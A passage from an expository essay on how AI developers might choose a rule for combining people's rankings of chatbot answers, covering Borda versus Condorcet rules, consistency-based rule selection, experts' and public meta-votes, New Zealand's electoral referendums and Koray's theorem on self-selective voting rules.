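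Under that assumption, they proved that Borda is robust to prediction errors. If one option's average score is far enough ahead of another's, the chance that errors will reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. But under rules that satisfy pairwise majority consistency, including Copeland and Kemeny, errors can reverse the order of two options even if every head-to-head majority is large, and adding voters does not help.

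Suppose 100 people rank ten charities. Sixty put the shelter first and the pantry second, while 40 put the pantry first and the shelter last. The shelter wins head-to-head, 60–40. Suppose also that the models predicting each person's ranking swap neighboring options a fifth of the time. About 12 of the 60 models will wrongly put the pantry ahead. Almost none of the other 40 will wrongly put the shelter ahead, because the two charities are at opposite ends of those rankings. The predicted result is 52–48 for the pantry, and with more voters the wrong result becomes more certain. Under Borda, the pantry leads by 840 points to 540 on the true rankings, and errors of this size hardly matter.

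But Borda reliably selects the pantry here, which will do little to reassure someone who thinks the shelter should win because 60 of 100 people prefer it. The proof shows that Borda reaches the same result from imperfect data as from perfect data, but not that the result is right.

Kahng and colleagues also favored Borda for the practical reason that people can understand it. The system shows an organization's average position in the predicted rankings of each of the four groups. These averages, and the weight given to each group, determine the organization's score. Although experts chose the rule, the participants set the weights themselves.

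Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist, co-wrote both this paper and the one by Ge and colleagues, which treats pairwise majority consistency as a core requirement. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they deal with different problems. Ge and colleagues assume that the developer knows people's real rankings, while Kahng and colleagues assume that it has only error-prone predictions. But a company that trains a chatbot faces both problems, because it wants to respect majorities and has to guess what people would think of answers they have never seen.

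### Letting a procedure pick the rule

A third approach limits the role of the expert's own taste as far as possible. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure called Aggregation by Consistency. On this view, a good rule would give much the same result if the exercise were repeated with other people. The idea comes partly from experiments in which two panels review the same research papers. At a leading machine learning conference, the panels disagreed about more than half of the accepted papers, which many people took as a sign that the process was arbitrary.

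A developer usually has only one set of voters, so the procedure makes two out of it:

1. Split the voters at random into two groups.
2. Apply each candidate rule to both groups separately, and measure how much its two results differ.
3. Repeat this for many random splits, and keep the rule with the smallest average difference.

Berker and colleagues measure the difference between two collective rankings by going through every pair of options. A pair adds 1 if the two rankings put it in opposite orders and ½ if either ranking has it tied. Without the ½ for ties, a rule that declared every option tied would always get a perfect score of 0.

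Their worked example compares plurality with veto, a rule that ranks options by how few voters put them last. A third of the voters rank the options abc, a third acb and a third bca, with at least two voters in each third. Under plurality, a has two thirds of the first places, b has one third and c has none. Both halves will put a above c unless every voter who ranks a first lands in the same half, which leaves a and c tied in the other. With two voters in each third, such ties add at most 1/16 to the expected difference. The same reasoning for b and c adds at most 1/4. The halves may well disagree about a and b, which adds at most 1. The expected difference is therefore no more than 1 + 1/16 + 1/4 = 1.3125, and the limit is lower still for larger groups.

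Veto compares options by how often they are ranked last, and across the whole electorate each option is ranked last equally often. If a has more last places than b in one half, it must have fewer in the other, so the halves either disagree about the pair or both have it tied. Each of the three pairs therefore adds at least ½, for a total of at least 1.5. The procedure keeps plurality, which seems sensible because the options in this profile differ in their number of first places but not last places.

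The essay example is less favorable to plurality. Those 19 rankings cover four responses, which form six pairs, and the expected difference is about 4.2 for plurality and 1.6 for Borda. If these were the only candidate rules, the procedure would keep Borda, and the chatbot would write the essay with a note on objections.

Berker and colleagues also prove what such a procedure can and can't do. They consider three properties:

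- Reversal symmetry: if every voter's ranking turns upside down, the procedure should switch to the mirror image of the rule it chose before. Veto is the mirror image of plurality, and Borda is its own.
- Plurality-shuffling consistency: if the first places give a clear ranking and everything below them is evenly scrambled, the procedure should pick plurality, at least once there are enough voters.
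- Union consistency: if two separate groups of voters lead to the same rule, the combined group should lead to it too.

Aggregation by Consistency has the first two properties but lacks union consistency. No procedure that treats all voters alike can have all three, so procedures for choosing a rule face an impossibility much like the one Arrow proved for the rules themselves. Berker and colleagues are not very troubled by the lack of union consistency, because they argue that a rule can suit two groups separately without suiting them combined. They also show that any procedure that picks the rule with the highest total satisfaction, however satisfaction is measured, fails the shuffling test.

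The procedure inherits some good properties from the candidate rules. If every candidate rule respects unanimity and elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, so does the procedure. But it can violate monotonicity even if every candidate rule satisfies it, because when a voter moves an option up, the procedure may switch to a different rule under which that option does worse. Berker and colleagues prove that every procedure that has reversal symmetry and treats voters alike has this defect, although it rarely appeared in their experiments.

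The calculation can be hard when the menu contains every rule that gives points for positions. Even checking whether one of these rules produces identical rankings on two given halves is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. In practice, sampling works well, and most of the experiments used ten random splits.

In one experiment, they generated rankings by adding noise to a known correct order, and the procedure picked the rule that statisticians would consider best for that kind of noise. They also tested it on 25 American city elections that used instant runoff. In 21 of these, at least one rule gave identical rankings on both halves in every split, but it was not always the same rule, and in several elections instant runoff was the least consistent rule of all. This supports their view that the best rule depends on the data. That makes it hard for a company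 to announce its rule beforehand, but it could announce the procedure and the menu of rules instead.

There is one serious gap, which Berker and colleagues acknowledge. They treat the rankings as fixed, but people who know how the procedure works might rank the options differently to influence which rule it picks.

### The theorists' own ballot

A developer that wants to defer to experts needs them to agree, at least roughly. In 2010, specialists in voting procedures met in Normandy to discuss which rule is best. Laslier (2011), in *And the loser is... Plurality Voting*, reports that they ended by voting on which rule their town should use to elect its mayor. Participants listed 18 rules, and 22 people voted. They used approval voting, in which each voter marks as many options as they like and the option with the most marks wins.

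| Approvals | Rules |
|---|---|
| 15 | Approval voting |
| 10 | Alternative vote (instant runoff) |
| 9 | Copeland |
| 8 | Kemeny |
| 6 | Two-round majority; Coombs |
| 5 | Simpson; majority judgment |
| 4 | Borda |
| 3 | Black |
| 2 | Range voting; Nanson |
| 1 | Leximin; top cycle; uncovered set |
| 0 | Plurality; Fishburn; untrapped set |

Approval voting won a vote that used approval voting, and every other rule had the support of fewer than half the voters. William Zwicker, who suggested the method, had expected the group to split over it and called his proposal a "conversational grenade", but nobody objected. William Gehrlein observed that "Approval Voting is the clear winner when voting is done by Approval Voting". Nicolaus Tideman wrote afterwards that he would not have recommended approval voting for deciding which rule is best, because that decision requires ranked ballots and more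 time.

Approval voting's win does not seem to depend on how the ballots were counted. Laslier recalculated the result in several other ways, for instance by dividing each person's single vote among all the rules they had approved, and approval voting still came first. But every recalculation used the same yes-or-no ballots, which can't show how a ranked vote would have ended.

The participants' reasons are more revealing than the totals. Dan Felsenthal holds that an option that beats every other by majority must win, and that nobody can meaningfully compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. He ranked range voting, which elects the option with the highest average rating, last of the 18 rules, while Laslier ranked it first. Laslier thinks that if 49% of people strongly prefer A and 51% slightly prefer B, A is the better choice. He ranked approval voting second, while Felsenthal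 ranked it sixteenth, two places below plurality.

No theorem will settle that argument. Both men know what the rules do, and they disagree about whether intensity should count.

The 22 ballots were cast hastily and concerned electing a mayor, so they support only limited conclusions. Some participants imagined a whole town voting and others a city council, and a few could not remember later how they had voted. Still, a developer who asked these experts which rule to use would have received different answers from different experts. Four of the 22 approved of Borda, the rule that standard preference training most closely resembles.

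### The values inside the advice

Axioms are value judgments, as Arrow said, so people can reject one without making a mistake, and more research might not bring experts to agree. The rule that Ge and colleagues propose satisfies all the axioms on their list. In the example with six answers, it would return exactly the ranking of the 60 people who like long, warm answers. The other 40 would get the order they want for only one pair, c′ over c, and only because everybody agrees about it. Someone who thinks that 40% of the people should have a real share in the outcome would still reject the rule.

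*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) begins with that thought. It considers a rule that will rank many batches of options over time, and proposes that a group making up 40% of the population should agree with its rankings on at least 40% of pairs in the long run. The usual rule averages people's weights. If 60% of people hold one set of weights and 40% hold the exact opposite, the average points in the majority's direction, so the minority loses every comparison.

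Their alternative, the angular mean, treats each set of weights as a direction and finds the direction with the smallest total squared angle to everyone's. In the 60–40 case, the angular mean lies 72 degrees from the majority's direction and 108 degrees from the minority's. If the options' features are spread evenly in all directions, the resulting rankings agree with the majority on 60% of pairs and with the minority on 40%. Baharav and colleagues prove that under this condition the angular mean gives every group at least its proportional share.

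They tested the idea on three sets of real preferences, one of them from the food-donation project. People's views in the original data were so similar that every rule passed, including Borda. When the researchers selected subsets with more disagreement, the angular mean did much better than ordinary averaging and often better than Borda. So two teams of experts have studied food donation and favored different rules, one because it worried about prediction errors and the other because it worried about minorities. The charity would have to decide which worry matters more to it, and it couldn't settle that by learning more about voting theory.

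Aggregation by Consistency also rests on a value, though it looks more neutral. It assumes that results should not depend on who happened to be in the sample. That value is reasonable, but it is different from fairness. Most customers of the hypothetical college-admissions assistant are well-off, so splitting them at random will produce two halves with roughly the same lopsided mix. A rule that gives too little weight to poorer students will do so in both halves, and the procedure will rate it as highly consistent.

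The test is also much less useful in a large survey. As the number of participants grows, each random half resembles the whole more closely, and any sensible rule will give almost the same result on both halves unless the options are nearly tied. With thousands of participants, Borda and a Condorcet rule could each be almost perfectly consistent and still produce different answers. The choice between them would then depend on a tiny difference in sampling noise, which is a strange basis for deciding how much a minority's views should count.

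Before the procedure can start, Berker and colleagues also have to decide which rules it can choose from. A rule that ignored the voters and always returned the same ranking would be perfectly consistent, so they exclude it by admitting only rules that treat all options alike. This restriction is hardly controversial, but it is a judgment about what makes a rule acceptable, which the consistency test can't provide.

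### Advice without the final word

These objections count much more against letting experts make the final choice than against listening to them. People who disagree about values can often agree that a particular rule is bad, and experts are good at identifying such rules. The 22 theorists in Normandy differed over whether majorities, intensity of preference or simplicity mattered most, but none approved plurality, which asks people only for their favorite answer and picks the most popular one. A company that uses plurality should probably take their judgment into account.

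The unanimity result is useful in the same way. People don't need a theory of fairness to object when a system ranks c above c′ although everybody prefers c′. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025), a short summary of the work with Ge, concludes that "it may be time to reconsider which algorithms are used". Developers can follow that advice by re-examining a method they adopted for other reasons, without committing to a particular replacement.

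Experts who reject a rule should say which failure they have in mind and when it would occur, because a rule that is bad for one purpose can be harmless for another. Nicholas Miller, another of the theorists in Normandy, pointed out that plurality works perfectly well in most American general elections, which usually have only two serious candidates.

Experts can also show people how a rule would affect them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, say that it remains unclear what should replace standard preference training. They assume, as Ge and colleagues do, that each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of features. They show that one list of numbers, called the model's impact, is then enough to calculate how much each person gains or loses from the model's behavior. The calculation also works in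 reverse, so someone can start with a requirement, such as a limit on how much any person or group may lose, and derive a way to train the model that achieves the highest total welfare within that limit.

Wojtowicz and colleagues apply the method to real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley-problem dilemmas about whom to save. A charity could use it to see how much total benefit it would give up by protecting the group that does worst, and then tighten or relax the limit. The limit is an input to the mathematics, which doesn't require an expert to set it.

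## The case for a vote of the affected people

Supporters of a public vote think the people who stand to gain or lose from an AI's behavior should decide how to weigh those gains and losses. They would let the affected population choose the whole aggregation rule in a meta-vote, with developers and experts as advisers.

### Values and consent

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (*AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, 2026) start from what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. They therefore count everyone affected as a stakeholder, which will often mean the public at large.

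Having a say is worth little if someone else decides how to count it. Choosing between plurality and the Borda count in the essay example means deciding whether a refusal's 13 last-place rankings should count against its six first-place rankings. That is a question of values, and knowing how to train a model or prove a theorem gives nobody special authority to answer it. Similarly, a surgeon can tell a patient the risks of an operation, but the patient decides whether to take them.

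*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* supports the claim that choosing a rule is a choice about values. It lists seven ways of handling disagreement, including weighting groups by population, weighting them equally and protecting the worst-off group, and treats each as a different moral priority. It also suggests that in high-stakes settings, both the rule and the safety limits on what an AI will do may need "participatory or institutional" justification. A legislature could provide institutional justification, so the survey supports public authority over the rule but not necessarily a popular vote.

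Bachmann and colleagues go further on the related question of how much weight each stakeholder group should have. They want it decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that technical arguments cannot override what the public wants. Group weights can be part of an aggregation rule, as they were at 412 Food Rescue.

An older argument is about consent. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau asked what gives a hundred people who want a master the right to vote on behalf of ten who do not. He answered that a majority can bind the minority only if everybody agreed to majority rule beforehand. On this view, a person outvoted in OpenAI's survey could fairly ask when they accepted its procedure.

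In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked of any rule for making constitutional choices, "How is the rule itself chosen?" (quoted in Barbera and Jackson's *Choosing How to Choose*, 2000). Any answer relies on another rule, which raises the same question. Barbera and Jackson observe that Buchanan and Tullock set this regress aside and concentrated on full consent. People can agree unanimously to a rule that does not require unanimity, because losing some decisions may be better than having to persuade everyone each time.

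A meta-vote among thousands of people will not get everyone's consent, because somebody will vote against the winning rule. That person has no more consented to the rule than they would have to a developer's choice. Equality is a stronger argument for the vote than consent. When people disagree about values and cannot all agree on a rule, equal votes at least avoid giving extra weight to the values of one company or profession. People may also value an equal vote for its own sake. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) starts from the observation that people care how decisions are made as well as what is decided.

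### How a meta-vote would run

If a developer wants the public to choose the rule for combining people's rankings of a chatbot's answers to contested requests, the organizers first have to decide who may vote. The all-affected principle rules out polling only subscribers, and an open online vote would favor whichever groups organized best. A random sample of the affected population, paid for their time, would avoid both problems if most of those invited took part. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking whom a consultation excluded and whether differences in power distorted the discussion.

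The menu should be short, since few people will study 18 rules. Experts could remove rules with serious defects, and should also watch for near-duplicates. Copeland and Kemeny pick the same answer whenever there is a Condorcet winner, so listing both could split their supporters if only first choices count. Some matters should stay off the menu. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* argues that a survey or weighted vote cannot justify curtailing fundamental rights, and the same applies to a meta-vote. Voters also need a way to reject the whole menu, because some may not want an AI to do the job under any rule. Bachmann and colleagues treat whether to build a system for a given use as the first collective decision.

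The organizers have to choose a meta-rule for counting votes on the rules, and it can change the winner just as an aggregation rule can. A final vote between two rules makes the last stage simple, but the method of picking the finalists still matters.

A vote on which rule to use also requires deciding how large a majority the winner needs. A simple majority seems fairer for the first vote, because a two-thirds requirement would protect the developer's existing rule, which nobody voted for. Rousseau thought that more important questions called for larger majorities, which is an argument for a higher bar on a choice this important. Voters could set one for later changes.

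A minimum turnout can let opponents defeat a rule by staying at home. Suppose the organizers invite 1,000 people and require 500 to vote. Of those invited, 280 support a new rule and 230 oppose it. If all 510 vote, the rule passes. If the opponents all abstain, turnout falls to 280 and the rule fails. With a random sample, it would be better to set no minimum and publish who declined to take part, so that outsiders can judge whether the voters still resemble the population.

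### Three kinds of ballot

The simplest ballot lists the rules by name and has voters rank them. It is easy to print and count, but a name like "Copeland" means nothing to most people, so their votes would depend almost entirely on the campaign or on which names they had heard before.

In a second kind of ballot, voters say which properties of a rule, or axioms, matter most to them, and a formula finds the rule that fits. Suzuki, Moretti and Aleandri (2025), in *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria*, study two such formulas proposed by the political scientist Hannu Nurmi. In their example, three voters rank six properties, and a property earns from six points for first place on a voter's list down to one for last. There are seven rules to choose from, including two more Condorcet rules, Dodgson and maximin.

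| Property | Points | Rules that have it |
|---|---|---|
| If a winner keeps its support and moves up in someone's ranking, it still wins | 13 | All except Dodgson |
| An option that more than half the voters rank first wins | 12 | Copeland, Kemeny, Dodgson, maximin, plurality |
| An option that loses every head-to-head contest never wins | 11 | Copeland, Kemeny, Borda |
| An option that beats every other head-to-head wins | 10 | Copeland, Kemeny, Dodgson, maximin |
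| If two separate groups pick the same option, they also pick it together | 9 | Plurality, Borda, approval |
| An option never wins if everybody prefers some other option | 8 | All except approval |

Nurmi's first method takes the properties in order and removes the rules that lack each one, stopping before it would remove every remaining rule. Dodgson is removed for lacking the first property, Borda and approval for lacking the second, and maximin and plurality for lacking the third. Copeland and Kemeny both have the fourth property but lack the fifth, so they tie for the win. The second method adds up the points for all the properties a rule has. Copeland and Kemeny tie again, with 54 points each, followed by maximin with 43, plurality with 42 and Borda with 41.

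This ballot lets people vote on principles directly, but it still depends on a choice of meta-rule, because its points are a Borda count. Voters may also have trouble seeing where their principles lead. One of the three voters puts agreement between separate groups first, followed by the properties with 8, 13, 12, 11 and 10 points in the table, in that order. If only that voter's list counted, Nurmi's first method would pick plurality. Someone who likes the principle might be dismayed to learn that, in the essay example, it leads to a refusal that 13 of 19 people rank last.

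*Voting by Axioms* (Schmidtlein and Endriss, 2023) uses axioms to settle each case without first choosing a rule. Its procedure starts with a ranked list of sets of axioms. A set forces a result if every rule that satisfies all its axioms gives that result. For each profile of votes, the procedure goes down the list until it reaches a set that forces a result.

Suppose the first set contains only the axiom that a Condorcet winner must win, and the second contains axioms that only the Borda count satisfies. In the essay example, the first set forces b, the survey of both sides. If there were no Condorcet winner, the procedure would move on to the second set and give the Borda result. If the two sets were reversed, the chatbot would write the essay with a note on objections, because the Borda axioms always force a result. The order of the axioms therefore matters as much as the choice of rule.

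Schmidtlein and Endriss leave open who should rank the sets of axioms. The public could, but six axioms form 63 sets, too many for anyone to rank. They suggest having people rank single axioms and then deriving an order for the sets, for instance by putting smaller sets first. Another option is to score each axiom, for instance by how hard it is to persuade people to accept it, and put the lowest-scoring sets first. The two methods can produce different orders, so somebody has to choose between them.

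The method could also mislead voters. Abramowitz and Mattei prove that decisions made by following axioms can still violate those axioms. For example, if all voters are to be treated alike, the result should stay the same when two people swap rankings, but different sets of axioms on the list might decide the case before and after the swap. Schmidtlein and Endriss show that this cannot happen with axioms that apply to one profile at a time, such as electing the Condorcet winner. They recommend their method mainly for small groups with few options and high stakes, which makes it more suitable for a council than for a mass vote.

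The third kind of ballot shows voters how a group of people ranked some answers and which answer each rule would pick. Voters then choose the result that seems fairest. They don't need to know any voting theory to have an opinion on whether six first places should outweigh 13 last places. AI can help prepare such examples, as the language models Du tested did when users still chose the rule themselves.

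People may look at the topic and vote for whichever rule gives their own side's answer. The organizers can reduce this risk by replacing the answers with letters, so that voters see only the pattern of support. They also have to choose the examples carefully, because common rules often agree. A random selection would reveal little about the differences, while a selection of conflicts would exaggerate how often the rules disagree. The ballot could show conflicts and state how common each kind is in real data, such as the rankings from OpenAI's survey.

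Worked examples of each rule's outcomes are probably the best basis for a public ballot. A short statement of the principle behind each outcome would help voters judge cases that the examples don't cover.

### New Zealand's votes on its voting system

New Zealand has held something close to a meta-vote three times. It used to elect its parliament by first-past-the-post, or plurality in each district, which could leave large minorities with almost no seats. In 1981, a third party won 21% of the vote but only two of 92 seats, according to the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections. A Royal Commission compared voting systems on ten criteria and in 1986 recommended mixed-member proportional (MMP), in which voters choose both a local candidate and a party, and the party votes determine each party's share of seats. Neither major party favored the change, but the National Party promised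 a referendum in its 1990 manifesto and won the election.

| Referendum | Question | Result | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992, non-binding | Keep first-past-the-post or change? | Change 84.7% | 55.2% |
| | Which of four alternatives? | MMP 70.5%, single transferable vote 17.4%, preferential voting 6.6%, supplementary member 5.5% | |
| 1993, binding | First-past-the-post or MMP? | MMP 53.9%, first-past-the-post 46.1% | 85% |
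| 2011, consultative | Keep MMP? | Keep 57.8%, change 42.2% | 74.2% |
| | Which system if the country changed? | First-past-the-post 46.7%, supplementary member 24.1%, single transferable vote 16.7%, preferential voting 12.5% | |

The results for the 1990s come from the New Zealand Electoral Commission's *A Royal Commission and two referendums*, and the turnout from *The 1992 referendum* in Te Ara, the national encyclopedia. The 2011 figures come from the Electoral Commission's *Overall Results* (2011), and the Commission gives that year's turnout as a share of enrolled electors. The 1993 and 2011 votes took place alongside general elections, which probably explains why more people took part than in 1992.

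These referendums show that a population can replace its voting rule against the wishes of the main parties and then, after 15 years of elections under the new rule, decide to keep it. They also show that the details of a meta-vote can decide its result. MMP's lead in 1992 was so large that almost any way of counting would have put it in the final, but it won the binding vote by less than eight points. First-past-the-post would have survived if the change had required 60% of the vote or the support of half of all electors, since only about 46% of electors voted for MMP.

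New Zealand had advantages that an AI developer would lack. It had an electoral roll, public money for information campaigns, and voters who had seen the old system's effects in every election. People have much less experience of how a chatbot combines opinions. New Zealand's experience is therefore encouraging for public votes on rules in general, but it is weaker evidence that such a vote would work for AI.

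### Whether voters would understand the choice

Experts sometimes disagree about voting rules after decades of study, so it seems optimistic to expect a good decision from people who have spent an afternoon on the subject. New Zealand's 2011 referendum provides some support for this worry, since a third of voters gave no valid answer to the question about alternative voting systems. Roberts describes this as abstention in *2011 referendum ballot paper*. Some of these people may have found the question too hard, and others may have seen no point in choosing a replacement for a system they wanted to keep.

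Information helped voters, but only partly. The New Zealand Electoral Commission's *Report of the Electoral Commission on the 2011 General Election and Referendum* (2012) says that 93% of voters knew about the referendum, and 81% of those felt fairly or very confident about making a decision. A vote to keep MMP would trigger an independent review of it, but in May only 2% of registered electors knew this. After a campaign that sent information to every household, 53% did, which still left almost half the electorate unaware of what one of the two main answers would lead to.

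Supporters of a meta-vote can reply that voters don't need to understand the mathematics, only what a rule does to people like them and people unlike them, which worked examples can show. A sample of a few hundred people could also spend several days on the question and hear from experts who disagree before voting. This reply is fairly convincing for a paid panel choosing among a few options. It is much weaker for a quick online poll, where a confident answer may reflect little more than the order of the options.

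Voters could misjudge their own interests, as could a developer or an expert acting on their behalf. The argument that the best-informed should decide because the public is ignorant would also apply to ordinary elections.

### An electorate without borders

New Zealand knew who its voters were, but a chatbot used all over the world has no electoral roll. The affected population is also hard to define because it depends partly on how the AI behaves. If a chatbot agrees to write targeted political messages, it affects everyone who votes in the relevant elections, but if it refuses, most of them may be unaffected. The organizers would therefore need to know how the AI will behave before they could identify the voters, who are supposed to help decide that behavior.

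One solution is to include everyone whom any of the available options could affect. For a general-purpose chatbot, that comes close to the whole world. Random sampling would make this manageable, because the sample does not have to grow with the population. The polling firm UMR (2011) surveyed 750 New Zealanders about the referendum with a margin of error of 3.6 points. A random sample of 750 people from the whole world would have about the same margin.

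Such a sample would be hard to draw. No list of the world's people exists, many are difficult to reach, and the organizers would have to translate every example without changing its meaning. Equal votes would also give the largest countries the most influence, which some people will consider fair and others a tyranny of the majority. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that civil society groups or regulators could represent people who cannot take part themselves. This would solve a practical problem, but someone would have to choose the representatives. Bachmann and colleagues also acknowledge that formal theory cannot replace the institutional work needed to reach marginalized groups.

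Many AI systems affect a more clearly defined group of people than a worldwide chatbot does. A city that uses AI to allocate housing can identify its residents, and a hospital knows its patients and staff. The case for a meta-vote is strongest for these systems. For a worldwide chatbot, a careful sample would include many people whom developers now leave out, but nobody could honestly call the sample's decision the will of everyone affected.

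### The power of whoever writes the ballot

A small group still has to write the ballot for a meta-vote, even though the vote is meant to take the choice away from such a group. In 2011 New Zealanders could not vote to keep MMP but change it, although UMR's survey asked about that option separately. A vote to keep MMP triggered a review, which offered something similar to voters who knew about it. In 1993, the change to MMP was combined with an increase in the number of members of parliament from 99 to 120, so people could not vote for one without the other.

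Leaving something off a ballot can change the winner even if nobody changes their mind. The three voters ranked six properties, two of which are about winning or losing every head-to-head contest. Removing those two doesn't change how each voter orders the other four. But plurality, which satisfies all four, now wins with 30 points, ahead of Copeland, Kemeny and maximin with 23 each. Nurmi's first method also picks plurality. The chatbot in the essay example would give a survey of both sides under the full list but decline under the shorter one.

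This is a serious objection, but there are ways to limit the power. According to the ACE Project, New Zealand's justice minister in the 1990s gave the job of informing voters to an independent panel headed by the Chief Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints against the government. A similar panel could write the ballot for an AI meta-vote. Members of the public could propose additions, and the panel could test different versions on a separate group to see whether they produce different winners.

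The organizers could also use a published formula to choose the arguments on the ballot. *Rules Before Oracles*, a 2026 paper on deliberative polls, gives the example of a city that asks residents whether to extend its night buses. The paper compares a random draw with a formula that considers both the themes an argument covers and the number of residents who endorse it. The formula selects two supporting arguments with 77 endorsements between them. A random draw could return a pair that covers just as many themes but has only 49 endorsements. Residents can check whether the city followed the formula, even if they dislike it.

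A vote divides the decision between the people who propose the options and the people who choose among them. Whoever writes the ballot still has influence, but voters can reject what the ballot-writers want. New Zealand's voters did so when they adopted an electoral system that neither major party favored. They had that chance only because a party promised a referendum and, once in government, held it. People outside an AI company can get a vote on the rule for combining their input only if the company offers one or a legislature requires it.

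## Whether a rule can be asked to choose itself

Even if a company or a legislature agrees to hold a meta-vote, somebody still has to choose the meta-rule, and people can argue about that as much as about the rules being voted on. A rule is self-selective if it picks itself when used to choose among rules. If a Borda count of the ballots elected the Borda count, for example, its supporters could say that it meets its own standard and needs no further rule to justify it. But some rules that nobody should want pass this test more reliably than sensible rules do.

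### From ranking answers to ranking rules

The test requires knowing how people would vote on rules. Researchers usually assume that people care only about results and can foresee them. Each voter would then rank the rules in the same order as they rank the options those rules would pick.

In the essay example, Borda picks a, a Condorcet rule picks b, the runoff picks c and plurality picks d. The 19 voters therefore rank the four rules as follows.

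| Voters | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Borda | Runoff | Condorcet | Plurality |
| 4 | Condorcet | Borda | Runoff | Plurality |
| 5 | Runoff | Borda | Condorcet | Plurality |
| 6 | Plurality | Condorcet | Borda | Runoff |

This is the original profile with the names changed, and changing the names makes no difference to a neutral rule. As Koray and Slinko point out, each of the four rules elects itself. For example, Borda wins the Borda count with the same 36 points that a had, and plurality wins under plurality with the same six first places that d had. The choice of meta-rule therefore already determines the result of the meta-vote. If the six people who want the chatbot to decline can persuade the organizers to count the meta-vote by plurality, they will get the outcome they want.

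The result also depends on having all four rules to choose from. If the organizers drop plurality, its six supporters move to their second choice, the Condorcet rule, which then has 10 of the 19 first places. The runoff now elects the Condorcet rule instead of itself. Borda still elects itself, with 23 points to 20 for the Condorcet rule and 14 for the runoff. But if Borda and the Condorcet rule are the only options, Borda elects the Condorcet rule too. All four rules amount to a simple majority vote when there are two options, and the Condorcet rule beats each of the others in such a vote, just as b beats every other response.

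### How a rule rejects itself

Koray and Slinko give a smaller example in which the Borda count does not select itself. Voters 1 and 2 rank five options a>b>c>d>e, and voter 3 ranks them e>b>c>d>a. With four points for first place, three for second, and so on down to zero, b wins the Borda count with 9 points to 8 for a. The only other rule available is voter 1's dictatorship, which always picks voter 1's favorite, here a. Voters 1 and 2 prefer a to b, so they prefer the dictatorship to Borda. A Borda count between the two rules therefore picks the dictatorship 2–1.

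Borda would also lose 2–1 to rules that are not dictatorships. Two of the three voters rank a first, so plurality and any Condorcet rule pick a, and both voters would prefer either rule to Borda. The result therefore doesn't require voter 2 to put voter 1 in charge just because they agree about one decision, which would seem mad.

Borda picks b because the third voter ranks b three places above a, while the other two each rank a only one place above b. The three-place gap is possible because there are other options between a and b. A vote between two rules has no other options, so each voter can give one side a lead of only one point, and the majority wins.

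A plurality vote on which rule to use can also reject plurality. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera and Kerman, 2025) gives an example with five voters. Two rank x first, while the other three each have a different favorite and rank x last. Plurality picks x. Borda picks y, which one voter ranks first and everyone else ranks second. The three voters who rank x last prefer y, so Borda beats plurality 3–2.

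### Koray's theorem

A rule that sometimes rejects itself might be tolerable if some other rule never did. The demanding version of the test is universal self-selectivity, which a neutral rule passes if it selects itself for every profile, any number of options, and every finite menu of neutral rules that includes it.

When two rules would pick the same option, voters have no reason to rank one above the other, so their ballots could list them in either order. The definition therefore requires a rule to elect itself for at least one way of ordering the tied rules. Requiring this for every ordering would be far too strict, because when all the rules on the menu pick the same option, any set of ballots is consistent with what the voters want, and a rule would have to elect itself under all of them.

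Koray (2000), in *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems*, proved that even with this allowance, dictatorships are the only neutral and unanimous rules that are universally self-selective when there are three or more options. A rule is unanimous if an option wins whenever everybody ranks it first.

A dictatorship passes because the dictator likes its result at least as much as any other, so they can rank the dictatorship first, and it wins. Koray and Slinko show that without the unanimity requirement, anti-dictatorships pass too. An anti-dictatorship always picks one particular voter's least favorite option. That voter ranks the rule last, so it picks itself.

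A result closely related to Arrow's theorem explains why nothing else passes. Suppose a universally self-selective rule picks x from a set of options. Remove some of the losing options, then make a menu containing the rule itself and, for each remaining loser, one rival rule that picks that loser from the original set. Voters rank the rules on this menu as they rank the remaining options. The rule must choose itself from the menu, and because it is neutral, it must also pick x from the remaining options. Removing losing options therefore never changes the winner, which is a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The runoff violates this condition in the essay example, where c wins but loses to b once d is removed.

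The next step is to show that the rule is Pareto efficient. Suppose the rule picks y even though everybody prefers x. If every option except x and y is removed, y must still win. But everybody now ranks x first, so by unanimity x must win. This contradiction means that the rule never picks an option when everybody prefers the same alternative to it.

The final step is to use the rule to compare the options two at a time. The results can't form a cycle, because the option the rule picks from any three must still win when either of the others is removed. The comparisons therefore produce an ordering that satisfies all of Arrow's conditions other than the ban on dictators, so by Arrow's theorem there must be a dictator.

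Koray and Slinko's proof of a more general result shows how the dictator arises. A group is decisive if it gets its way between any two options whenever its members agree and everybody else disagrees with them. Suppose a decisive group that leaves somebody out is divided into two parts. The first part ranks three options abc, the second part ranks them bca, and everybody outside the group ranks them cab. The whole group prefers b to c, so b beats c. If b also beats a, the second part has got its way against everybody else. If a beats b, then a must beat c, since there are no cycles, and the first part has got its way against everybody else. Either way, one of the two parts is decisive. Repeating the argument shrinks the group until one person is left, and a few more steps show that this person always gets their way.

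A rule that decides two-way contests by majority can fail to choose itself, even with only three voters. If they rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then whichever option the rule picks, two of the three voters prefer another one. When the rule has to choose between itself and a rival that picks that other option, those two voters favor the rival, so the rule elects the rival.

The theorem's conclusion also holds when a rule faces only one rival. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman proved that a neutral rule that always elects itself against a single rival also does so from any larger set of rules, so only dictatorships pass the easier test too. Countries usually hold this kind of vote, with one proposed replacement for the current rule. In a 1918 referendum, 66.8% of Swiss voters chose proportional representation over the existing majority system, and in 2011, 67.9% of British voters kept first-past-the-post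 rather than switch to instant runoff.

### What the theorem assumes

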